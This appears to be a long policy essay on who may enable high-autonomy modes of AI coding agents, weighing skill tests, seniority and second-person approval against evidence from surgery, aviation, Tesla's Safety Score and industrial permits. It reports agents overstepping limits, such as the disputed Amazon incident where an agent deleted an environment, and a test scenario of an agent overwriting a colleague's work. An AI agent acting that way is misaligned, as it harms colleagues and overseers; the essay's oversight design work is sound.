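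In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) found no relationship between skill scores and complications in 164 robotic operations on the upper digestive system, liver and pancreas. The scores averaged 19.9 out of 25 with a standard deviation of less than one point, and a test can't separate safe people from unsafe ones when nearly everyone gets the same score. The raters also saw only short segments of operations that lasted four and a half hours on average.

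An operator test should therefore use the kind of work the operator will supervise, and it should be hard enough for candidates' scores to differ. None of these studies shows that hospitals' permission rules protect patients, because those rules mostly count operations rather than measure skill. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) supports formal approval of robotic surgeons but acknowledges that no data yet connect such approval to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes.

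### What licensing research adds

Economists have studied whether requiring a qualification improves quality, usually by comparing places or periods with different licensing laws, and their findings are mixed. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees estimated that US midwifery licensing in the early twentieth century, when many midwives had little formal training, reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Angrist and Guryan found that compulsory tests for US teachers were associated with higher pay but no clear improvement in teachers' qualifications.

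Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson studied an online marketplace for home repairs and improvements. Stricter licensing laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction. Customers can judge whether a plumber arrived on time but may not notice dangerous wiring behind a wall, so their satisfaction could fail to reflect some of the benefits of licensing.

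The drawbacks of licensing are easier to find. Blair and Chung estimated that it reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. A 2015 White House review estimated that it raises prices by 3% to 16%. Licensing keeps out some people who would have been dangerous, but also many who would have done the work well.

Unlike a state that restricts an occupation, a company that restricts a mode suffers the delays and benefits from the avoided accidents itself, so it has a reason to drop a requirement that doesn't work. The employees who write the test may not share that reason, particularly if they already have the permission and enjoy having others ask them for help. The research strongly supports short, specific tests, but gives only weak support for long courses that everyone must attend. Support for a qualification is strongest where the possible harm is severe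 and many applicants lack some basic knowledge.

### Tesla's Safety Score

The closest precedent among consumer products is Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta, which steered, accelerated and braked on city streets while the driver remained responsible. Like an agent in auto mode, the car acted without first getting approval, and a person was supposed to notice and correct its mistakes.

Tesla released the beta to a small group of drivers in October 2020. In September 2021, it let other US owners who had paid for Full Self-Driving request access, and began giving them a Safety Score from 0 to 100. The score combined five measures:

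- forward-collision warnings
- hard braking
- aggressive turning
- following other cars too closely
- being locked out of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, after ignoring its warnings

Tesla derived the formula from data on its own fleet, so the score may have predicted crashes in ordinary driving reasonably well. But four of the five measures tested whether the person drove gently, and only the Autopilot measure concerned how well they supervised automation.

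In October 2021, about a thousand owners with perfect scores were the first to gain access this way. Tesla then lowered the required score in steps, to 80 by September 2022. That November, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, announced that anyone in North America who had bought the option could have the beta on request. It reached about 400,000 customers in the United States and Canada by early 2023. In spring 2024 Tesla waived the purchase requirement too, giving US owners with compatible cars a free one-month trial.

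The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator, found problems before and after Tesla dropped the score. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles because the software could roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had designed that behavior, so choosing better drivers could not have removed the fault, although an alert driver could have braked. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles after the regulator found that the beta could break traffic rules at intersections, for example by going straight ahead from a turn-only lane. Tesla addressed both problems with software updates.

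The regulator opened a further investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as fog or sun glare, including one that killed a pedestrian. Earlier that year it had closed a long investigation of Autopilot, which had never required drivers to have a minimum score. It concluded that Autopilot had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged and that this had contributed to fatal crashes.

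The evidence shows neither that the score kept the roads safe until Tesla abandoned it nor, despite the early recall, that the score was useless. The software changed repeatedly while the pass mark was falling, and the number of cars grew enormously, which would produce more reports even if the rate of problems stayed constant. The first drivers admitted were also enthusiasts willing to drive very carefully for weeks to get access.

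Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that customers using the Safety Score were 30% less likely to crash than others. Those customers may have been safer drivers already, and some may have driven carefully only while they were being scored. Owners also described unsafe ways to protect a score, such as running a yellow light to avoid braking hard.

Tesla could have tested the value of the score by admitting a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, giving them all the same software, and checking whether those with higher scores had fewer crashes while using it. Comparing drivers just above and just below the pass mark would not show whether the score was useful, because those below it had no access to the beta.

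An organization should set its pass mark before it knows how many people will fail, and write down what evidence would justify changing it. Otherwise, pressure to admit more people can lead it to lower the standard step by step, even if nobody has shown that the lower standard is safe.

### A practical test for agent operators

The following test is for someone who wants to use auto mode on a team's shared project. The candidate is a billing analyst, and the task is the invoice correction. The examiner prepares a copy of the project with invented customers, fake passwords and a test repository that contains a colleague's recent work.

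1. The analyst chooses and sets up the environment. A good answer is a container that can reach only the test repository, with a password that works nowhere else. The examiner then tries to reach another website and another repository from inside it. This practical check matters because the pilots in the engine-fire experiment gave the right answer on paper after doing the wrong thing in the simulator.

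2. The analyst writes down what the agent may change. The examiner looks for the invoice files, the analyst's own branch, and a rule against overwriting other people's work. Such a statement prevented most of the automated reviewers' misses in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but those researchers already knew the right limits. This part of the test shows whether the analyst can work them out.

3. The analyst reviews a recorded session of 50 actions, ten of which are harmful. The recording includes the agent's log and the finished code, because someone who uses auto mode rarely sees a prompt for each action. A force push is visible in the log. Another planted action runs a script with a harmless name that deletes a different team's files, so the analyst has to open the script. A third leaves refunds out of a bill and still passes the automatic checks.

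4. The analyst stops a live agent and repairs the damage. Partway through a second session, the agent overwrites the colleague's work. The analyst has to stop it, make sure that no process it started is still running, restore the lost work from another copy and tell the colleague what happened. The examiner inspects the repository afterwards.

The third part also needs a limit on false alarms, such as four across the 40 ordinary actions, because otherwise a candidate could pass by objecting to everything. The other three parts should each be compulsory, because a high score for spotting bad commands doesn't help someone who can't stop the agent.

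The test should depend on the mode. Someone who wants to answer approval prompts in Manual mode should be tested on actions shown one at a time, under time pressure. For bypass mode, the test should mostly cover the choice of environment, since neither the operator nor a reviewer will stop individual actions.

### Pass marks and the length of the test

Suppose the pass mark for the third part is eight out of ten. Someone with a 50% chance of catching each harmful action has a 5.5% chance of passing, which is the sum of the chances of catching exactly eight, nine and ten, or (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024. Someone with an 80% chance of catching each one has only a 68% chance of passing, so this test turns away almost a third of these fairly good operators.

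A longer test can do better, but only with a suitable pass mark:

| Harmful actions | Pass mark | Chance of passing for someone who catches half | Chance for someone who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 63.0% |
| 20 | 14 | 5.8% | 91.3% |
| 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 99.2% |

Doubling the test to 20 harmful actions and keeping the pass mark at 80% makes it slightly harder for the better operator, who scores 80% on average, to pass. Lowering the mark to 14 out of 20 keeps out nearly as many weak candidates as the ten-action test and admits most of the good ones. A test with 40 harmful actions separates the two very well, but reviewing them among enough ordinary actions could take most of a day.

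The mix of applicants also affects the result. If 80 of 100 applicants catch half of the harmful actions and the other 20 catch 80%, about 18 people will pass the ten-action test, four of them from the weaker group. Retakes add to this problem, because someone who catches half has a 16% chance of passing at least once in three attempts at different versions of the test. But the chance for someone who catches 80% rises to 97%, so a limited number of retakes is still reasonable.

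These calculations assume that all the harmful actions are equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. Real actions will vary in difficulty, and a candidate who doesn't think to open scripts may miss every action hidden in them. The examiner should therefore use several kinds of harmful action, and look at which ones a candidate missed as well as how many.

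The standard is also far above what ordinary people have managed. If a person caught 13.6% of harmful actions, the average in Anthropic's study of paid testers, the chance of catching eight out of ten would be about four in a million. Candidates would probably do better than that because they know the session contains harmful actions. For the same reason, passing the test doesn't guarantee that they will be as attentive during routine work.

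Nobody has yet shown that a test like this predicts accidents with agents. A large company could find out by comparing operators' scores with their later incidents, as Birkmeyer and colleagues compared surgeons' ratings with complications. Serious accidents may be too rare for that at first, but blocked actions and near misses would provide earlier evidence. Ideally, the company would also let some low scorers use the mode in a safe environment, because otherwise it would have no data on whether people who fail the test cause more incidents.

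### Retesting when the model changes

An agent can change more in a week than an aircraft does in years. A new model may make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, or it may find ways around a block that stopped the old model. Varban found that skill in one operation didn't predict results in a closely related one, which is a reason not to assume that a qualification on the old model carries over to the new one.

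But a full test after every release would be impractical, and people would soon treat it as a formality. The aviation rules suggest a compromise. Pilots need another practical test to add another type of aircraft to a Category III authorization, but they don't need a new type rating after every repair. An organization could require a full retest when the operator's role or the agent's access changes, such as a move from Manual mode to auto mode or a first connection to production systems. For a new model in the same mode with the same access, a shorter test on newly discovered failures should be enough.

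Someone other than the operators should decide which changes are important, because operators may not notice a change. The person responsible for the test could run its recorded tasks on each new model before the organization adopts it. If the new model makes a kind of mistake that the current test doesn't cover, operators need at least the shorter test.

Operators also need to be retested after long breaks. An operator who hasn't used an agent for six months may have forgotten how to stop it, and the controls may have moved. A short exercise in stopping an agent and recovering from damage would cover both problems. It would also help frequent users whose agents rarely fail, because they get little practice at recovery.

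### Letting newcomers practice

A qualification that requires practice can shut people out if only qualified people are allowed to practice. Surgeons learning to use robots face this problem. In an illustrative calculation, Harris and colleagues estimate that one robot could give about ten surgeons a case each week. When a hospital buys its first robot, senior surgeons are learning at the same time as trainees, and the trainees may have to wait. Stony Brook's policy limits robotic privileges to full-time faculty, partly to keep enough patients for its teaching programs. This excludes some surgeons for reasons unrelated to their skill, though it may be a good use of a scarce machine.

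Agents are much easier to share than surgical robots. Nobody needs permission to run an agent in a disposable container with public code and no passwords, even in bypass mode, so beginners can watch it make real mistakes without endangering anyone. Similarly, pilots whose passenger privileges have lapsed can regain them by flying without passengers or in a simulator. An organization that introduces a qualification should offer such a practice environment from the first day, along with old test sessions that beginners can review and compare with the answers.

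Practicing alone in a container doesn't teach a newcomer which files belong to another team, or which harmless-looking table the payroll system depends on. They could learn those things by running an agent on the real project while a qualified colleague watches, much as surgeons perform their first robotic operations under supervision. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports a consensus that earlier surgical experience, simulation and structured supervision can together shorten the learning period for some procedures from over 150 cases to between 12 and 15.

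Supervised sessions take time from the people who are best at the work. The sessions are easiest to justify for access to customer data or production systems, where a beginner's mistake would affect other people. For a small team with good backups, a practice container and the test may be enough.

The test should not depend on a job title or a fixed number of hours. Accountants and other people outside software can know a task well enough to supervise an agent, but they are the most likely to lack the usual credentials. If they fail mainly because they don't know how to restore a repository, the organization can teach them the commands in an afternoon and test them again.

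## Requiring seniority or a second person's approval

An organization that wants a simpler rule than a skill test could let only people with enough years of experience turn on a high-autonomy mode, or let anyone turn it on with a second person's approval. Many companies would combine the two by requiring a senior engineer's approval. Doing so assumes that a second review catches mistakes and that senior people are better reviewers. Either assumption could be true without the other, so it makes sense to decide on them separately.

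### Doctors' years in practice

Medicine has some of the most extensive research on whether long-serving professionals do better work. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered studies published since 1966 that compared doctors' knowledge or quality of care with their age or years in practice. Most of the 62 results went against the older doctors:

| Result as years in practice increased | Number of results |
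|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, no link on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 |

Many of the studies measured whether doctors followed current standards, such as guidelines for cancer screening. A doctor who trained 30 years ago learned different standards and may not have caught up. Most of the studies also compared doctors of different ages at one point in time, so they can't show whether individual doctors got worse or each generation was better trained than the last.

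Later research qualifies the result. Tsugawa and colleagues examined deaths among older US hospital patients in two large studies, one of hospital physicians (2017) and one of surgeons (2018). Both adjusted for differences between patients.

| Doctor's age | Deaths, patients of hospital physicians | Deaths, patients of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% | 6.6% |
| 40 to 49 | 11.1% | 6.5% |
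| 50 to 59 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 60 or over | 12.1% | 6.3% |

Patients of older physicians died more often, while patients of older surgeons died slightly less often. Among physicians who treated many patients, age made no difference to death rates, which suggests that regular practice matters more than the length of a career.

The review *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* found no clear link between experience and overall quality of care, but it did find that more experienced doctors provided safer care, particularly in surgery. That is a point in favor of requiring seniority, since the purpose of a permission rule is safety.

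Supervising an agent takes practical skill, as surgery does, and current knowledge, as following screening guidelines does, and it's hard to say which matters more. Knowledge of how a particular agent fails probably goes out of date faster than medical guidelines do, because vendors replace their models so often. An engineer with fifteen years' experience gained nearly all of it before coding agents existed. But some of that engineer's practical skills, such as restoring a damaged database, change slowly.

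### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

The United States has tried a strict experience requirement for airline pilots, and people still dispute whether it works. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, when the correct response is to lower it. Congress then required co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then a co-pilot could start at an airline with about 250 hours.

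The crash is a poor argument for the new minimum for flight hours, because both pilots would have met it. The captain had about 3,400 hours and the co-pilot about 2,200. The captain had also failed several flight tests during his career, which an hours requirement doesn't take into account.

The main US pilots' union defends the 1,500-hour rule and points out that US airline accidents killed very few passengers between 2013, when it took effect, and January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. But the same reforms brought better stall training, and new limits on pilots' working hours followed, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed. Regional airlines object that it makes pilots scarce and that many new pilots build their hours by towing banners or teaching beginners in small aircraft. Both sides have money at stake, since scarcity raises pilots' pay and airlines'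 costs.

The *Pilot Source Study* (2010), by a group of US university aviation departments, compared the training records of about 2,100 pilots newly hired by regional airlines. Those hired with 500 to 1,000 flight hours did best. This is evidence against a high minimum, but not strong evidence, because the study measured progress in training rather than accidents, and airlines may have hired pilots with few hours only if they were impressive in other ways. The universities also had an interest in the result, since the study favored graduates of programs like theirs.

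Congress kept the rule in 2024. It does require fewer hours of pilots with relevant training, an idea that a company could use. Former military pilots need only 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degree programs need 1,000. An organization that requires three years' experience before someone may use auto mode on a shared project could at least waive part of that for anyone who passes a practical test.

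### What a senior person can add

Seniority may be a better reason to choose someone as an approver than as an operator. An approver needs to know about the wider system, including things that aren't in the request or the code. For example, an agent might propose renaming a column in the invoice table. The change passes every test in the billing project, but a senior engineer may remember that the finance team's month-end report uses the same column and that the old name is written into a spreadsheet nobody maintains. People learn this fairly naturally by working in one organization for a long time, but fifteen years at other companies would not teach it.

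An approver also needs enough authority to refuse. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part, and found that in 31 of them a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and co-pilots normally share the flying about equally. The junior pilot could often have noticed the error, but would have had to correct a superior to stop it.

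The same thing could easily happen with agents. If a head of engineering asks a new hire to approve bypass mode on a production server, the new hire will probably agree. A senior approver could refuse more comfortably, but a company can also give a junior approver the authority to refuse by stating in advance that a refusal stands until someone outside the requester's reporting line overrules it.

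These advantages don't show that a senior person will read a command more carefully. A direct test of that skill is better evidence than rank.

### Permits for dangerous work

Chemical plants and oil platforms have a long history of requiring a second person's approval. Before maintenance that could cause a fire or release gas, workers need a permit to work. This is a written document that describes one job, its dangers, the precautions and the hours during which the permit is valid. A typical job goes through these steps:

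1. The person in charge of the work applies for a permit.
2. The person responsible for that part of the plant checks the precautions, for example that someone has closed and locked the valves on both sides of a pump, and signs.
3. The workers' supervisor signs to accept the conditions.
4. If the work runs past the end of a shift, the outgoing crew explains its exact state to the incoming one.
5. When the work is finished, the supervisor hands the equipment back, and the person responsible checks that it is safe before anyone restarts it.

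The permit authorizes the job, sets out how people will do it safely, and serves as notice to everyone else that the equipment isn't in its normal state.

Plants use a similar procedure to bypass an interlock, a device that automatically prevents a dangerous condition, such as one that closes a valve when a tank is nearly full. Technicians sometimes have to disable it to test or repair it. IEC 61511, an international standard for such systems, requires authorization and a substitute form of protection while the interlock is off. An agent's bypass mode also switches off automatic protection, so the same form suits it quite well:

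| Entry | Interlock on a tank | Bypass mode on a build server |
|---|---|---|
| What is off | The device that closes the inlet valve | The automated reviewer, for one agent |
| Reason | A technician is replacing the level sensor | The reviewer keeps blocking a legitimate mass renaming of files |
| Substitute protection | A worker watches a second gauge, beside a manual valve | A fresh backup, and no access to other repositories |
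| Time limit | Four hours | Two hours |
| Return to normal | The technician tests the interlock and a supervisor signs | An administrator confirms that the reviewer is on and that nothing the agent started is still running |

The most useful entry on the form is the one for substitute protection. An approver who sees only "please enable bypass mode for the renaming" has to judge whether the operator is trustworthy. If the form lists a backup, the approver can check that it exists. If the operator can't name any substitute protection, the approver has a good reason to refuse.

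### How permits failed on Piper Alpha

The North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha had a permit system when 167 people died there on 6 July 1988. Many of the people who could have described the last minutes died, so the public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, had to reconstruct the most likely sequence of events.

Two permits applied to the same pump that day, one for an overhaul that had not really begun and the other for work on the pump's safety valve. Contractors had removed the valve and couldn't refit it before their shift ended, so they left a metal cover over the opening. The night crew never learned that the valve was missing.

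At about 9:45 p.m., the platform's other pump for the same liquid stopped and would not restart. The night crew knew about the overhaul permit but believed the first pump was otherwise intact, so they prepared to use it. Gas escaped around the metal cover, and the first explosion followed at about 10 p.m.

Each permit described its own job correctly, but the system failed because nothing linked the permits and the people making the decision did not have the relevant one in front of them. The platform kept suspended permits in a different office from the control room. Cullen also found that people on the platform routinely departed from the written procedure, for example by signing permits without inspecting the work, and that managers took the absence of complaints as a sign that the system worked.

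When a team runs several agents, two approvals that are reasonable on their own could conflict. One approver might let an agent switch off a database's nightly backup for maintenance, while another, believing that last night's backup exists, lets a second agent delete old records. Open approvals should therefore appear in one list, arranged by the system they affect rather than by the person who asked.

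A separate decision about automatic protection made the fire harder to fight. The crew had switched the platform's main fire pumps from automatic to manual starting so that divers wouldn't be pulled into the water intakes. This was a sensible precaution, but an earlier audit had recommended it only when divers were working near the intakes. The crew did it whenever divers were in the water, which left the pumps on manual for far longer than necessary. After the explosion, nobody could reach the pumps to start them.

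### Double-checking medicines

Permit systems show how sign-off should work, but they provide few figures on how many mistakes a second person catches. Hospitals have better figures because many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them.

An Australian hospital trial published in 1992 compared having one nurse give medicines with having two do it, over several months on wards for older patients. Nurses made about 3.0 errors per 1,000 doses when working alone and about 2.1 when working in pairs. Adding a second nurse reduced errors by almost a third, but prevented fewer than one error for every 1,000 double checks.

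In a 2018 randomized trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses prepared medicines for a simulated patient. The researchers planted two errors: a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, and the wrong vial.

| Planted error | Found with one nurse checking | Found with two nurses checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

The trial involved only about 40 pairs of nurses, so chance could have produced much of the difference for the wrong dose, but two-thirds of the pairs still missed that error. The second person helped most with the wrong vial, which was easier to notice because a nurse only had to read the label. To find the wrong dose, a nurse had to redo a calculation.

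In a 2020 review of 13 studies, Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines. Few of the studies were of good quality, and few recorded how the second nurse did the check.

When a second nurse checks a medication dose independently, they work it out from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse is given the answer and confirms it ("that's five milliliters, isn't it?"). Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital, whose policy required a double check for 3,563 of them. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of those 3,563 doses (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). Primed checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors than a check by one nurse. Independent checks were too rare for the researchers to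 measure how well they worked.

A second approver may catch far fewer harmful actions if they often defer to the operator. Suppose an operator misses 40 of 100 harmful actions, and a second person working alone would also miss 40%. If the second person checks independently, 16 harmful actions get past both (40% of 40). If they simply agree with the operator three-quarters of the time, 30 of the operator's 40 misses go through without a real check and four of the other ten get past the check, so 34 get past both. An approval given without a real check would look the same in the records as one given after a check.

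Even the figure of 16 is optimistic, because it assumes the two people miss things for unrelated reasons. An operator may also check less carefully because someone else will look later. If that raised the operator's misses from 40 to 60, 24 would get past both people, even if the second person's misses were still unrelated to the operator's.

A request to approve an agent's work usually comes with the operator's explanation, and often with the agent's summary of its changes, so the approver is nearly always influenced before checking the work. An approver could get closer to an independent check by reading the original task first, writing down which files should change, and only then opening the list of files that did. When the request is to enable a mode, the approver could look up what the agent's account can reach instead of reading the operator's description of it. Nobody seems to have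 tested either habit with agents, but both take little effort, and the second takes about a minute if the company's access records are in order.

### Approval for a whole system

Approvers can also review a system once and set the conditions for its use, instead of reviewing each action. The US military does this for autonomous weapons under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator.

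Under the 2023 version, most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the head of research and engineering before development, and the head of acquisition and sustainment before use.

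Before approving development, the officials have to verify that the design will let commanders exercise appropriate judgment and that the weapon will stop or ask for input if it can't keep to the intended time and area. Before approving use, they have to verify that tests have demonstrated this, that adequate training exists, and that operators can understand the controls and switch functions off. Senior approval doesn't replace individual qualification, because the armed services must separately certify that operators have had that training.

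An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A company could copy this almost directly by making its approval of an agent lapse when the model changes substantially or the agent gains access to another system.

The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. It also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it is only an analogy for software agents. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that separate Pentagon guidance on that subject took effect on 8 September 2026.

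The senior review's effectiveness is hard to judge because there is little public sign that it has been used. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review for those that did. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls a significant loophole. Congress has since required that it be notified of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

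A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone using the 2023 version as a model should check what has replaced it. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would handle the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee also approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review into law and create a record of failures and near misses.

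OpenAI applies a similar idea to its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A review before staff use makes sense because a model inside the company may have access to its code and computers, so it can do damage before any customer sees it.

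Who makes the final decision also matters. Under the earlier process in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assessed the remaining risk and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. Leaders have the broadest view of the company but also the strongest commercial reasons to go ahead. OpenAI replaced much of that framework in August 2026, and according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, its requirements now vary with the level of risk. To judge whether a review is a real check, an outsider would need to know how often it had delayed or stopped a model.

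### Amazon's disputed incidents

Two episodes at Amazon come up often in arguments for second approvals, and the company disputes the usual account of both.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. According to the newspaper, engineers let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers reportedly did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have. The newspaper also reported another such incident.

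Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role, a set of access rights that was too broad, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim of a second event entirely false. But it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

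The two accounts of the cause can both be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action in the same incident where a role is too broad to stop it. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the damage whether a person or an agent was using it. The agent may still have mattered, because a person with the same access might never have thought of deleting the environment. The new peer review is consistent with either account, since a colleague might have noticed the excessive access or questioned the deletion.

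In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages in its online store, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

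Amazon's denial doesn't conflict with the peer review it announced earlier, because that review applied to production access whether or not AI was involved. It is unclear from the public statements whether managers discussed or planned a senior sign-off rule. Amazon is therefore a reasonable example of adding peer review after an incident, but a poor example of requiring seniority.

The wiki incident also shows a limit of sign-off. A senior approver who consulted the same outdated page would have agreed with the engineer. Checking the live system would have been more likely to expose the mistake.

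### The load on approvers

Agents produce changes faster than people can review them, so an approval rule that sounds modest can be impossible to follow. Suppose a company has 180 engineers whose agents each produce six changes a day, and 20 senior engineers who must approve them. That is 1,080 changes a day, or 54 for each senior engineer. At ten minutes per change, each senior engineer would spend nine hours a day on approvals.

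| Share of changes that need sign-off | Reviews per senior per day | Time per senior per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54 | 9 hours |
| 25% | 13.5 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 10% | 5.4 | 54 minutes |
| 5% | 2.7 | 27 minutes |

Ten minutes may be too little. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who found a hidden defect took slightly longer than that on average, even though the tasks were tiny. The load also grows with the agents' output. If each engineer's agents start producing twelve changes a day, the 5% rule takes 54 minutes instead of 27.

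The seniority requirement causes most of the problem in the first row. If all 200 people shared the reviews equally, each would have 5.4 a day, which would take 54 minutes. An organization that wants a second person to review every change can probably manage it with peers, but not if the reviewer must be senior. It could have peers review ordinary changes and have seniors review those where knowledge of the wider system matters.

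Sending only 5% of changes to seniors works if that 5% includes most of the dangerous ones. Suppose it includes 70% of them and a careful senior catches 60% of those. Sign-off would then catch 42% of all dangerous changes. If the selection rule picked changes at random, sign-off would catch 3%. Within any realistic range, the quality of the rule therefore matters more than the approvers' skill.

Operators shouldn't be the only ones to decide which changes need approval, because someone who has failed to see a danger won't report it. Rules based on what a change affects are more dependable. A company might require sign-off for anything that alters the structure of a database, access rights, payments or backups. It should also send the seniors a small random sample of the rest. A sample equal to 1% of all changes would take each senior about five minutes a day and would gradually reveal what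 the rule misses.

Approving the use of a mode takes much less work than approving changes. If each of the 180 engineers needs a new approval for auto mode every three months, each of the 20 seniors handles nine requests per quarter. Spending half an hour on each request to check the agent's access and the backups would take a senior four and a half hours per quarter. But this approval can't catch a bad change that an agent makes six weeks later.

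### Approval without control

Approvers with too many requests usually keep approving but spend less time on each one. If the 20 seniors each set aside two hours a day for all 1,080 changes, they would still sign every change, but they would have just over two minutes for each. Their attention would probably also fall as the day went on, as it did for people who answered many permission prompts.

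Military policy has an extreme version of this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to decide on an attack can become a rubber stamp. The advocacy group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defense. A minimum gives the operator time to think but doesn't ensure that they use it. For software, a company could more usefully limit how many requests each approver handles in a day and let the rest wait.

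A low refusal rate may mean that approvers have stopped reading, or that operators send only good requests because they know someone will check. To find out, the company could occasionally plant a request that deserves refusal, such as one for bypass mode that cites a backup that doesn't exist, and see whether the approver notices. Approvers should know that this happens, but not when. The hospital evidence suggests also watching how approvers check, because the signature looks the same whether the check was primed or independent.

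Whoever signs the approval can also become the person blamed if the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and this person protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. In one of Elish's examples, the accident at Three Mile Island, much of the early blame fell on operators who had been working with a misleading indicator light.

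A senior engineer who approves 54 changes a day is in much the same position. After an outage, the records will show that the engineer approved the change that caused it, but not that the company allowed only two minutes to read it. The threat of blame could make approvers more careful if they have enough time. Otherwise, they can protect themselves only by refusing nearly everything, which brings back the pressure to avoid review, or by approving changes and hoping nothing goes wrong.

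A company can reduce this risk by holding each person responsible for what they control. Someone who approves bypass mode for two hours on one server should answer for having checked the backup and the access rights. The operator should answer for what happens during those two hours, because only the operator can see the agent's work and stop it. If the company wants the approver to share responsibility for the work, it has to let the approver watch the session and end it. The manager who decides how many changes each approver must handle should answer for that number.

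## Licensing the organization instead of the individual

Several people influence what an unattended agent does. An administrator gives it access, an operator sets the task, and an approver may have agreed to the mode weeks earlier. If nobody controls each action, it can make sense to license the organization and hold it responsible for the result. Regulators of drones and self-driving cars have faced this problem longer than companies with AI agents, and the United States and Britain are moving part of the responsibility from the pilot or driver to a company.

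### US rules for drones flown out of sight

Each flight under Part 107, the current US rule for small commercial drones, has one pilot who is directly responsible for the drone and has final authority over its operation (eCFR, *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command*). The pilot or a network of observers must normally keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that operators need an individual waiver to fly farther, and Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the example of a pipeline company that has to manage 20 waivers.

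In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. In these rules an "operator" is usually a company, not the person supervising a flight. A company that wanted to inspect power lines would go through roughly these steps:

1. It chooses a drone whose manufacturer has tested it against industry standards and declared that it complies.
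2. It applies for a permit if the operation is small and low-risk, or for a certificate if the drones are heavier, faster or more numerous.
3. It gets the FAA's approval for the area, after stating the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and what happens if it loses contact with a drone.
4. It appoints an operations supervisor, who is responsible for safety and security overall, and flight coordinators, who watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Both must pass government security checks.
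5. It records every flight, including who was assigned to it, and reports events such as a loss of control or damage of more than $500.

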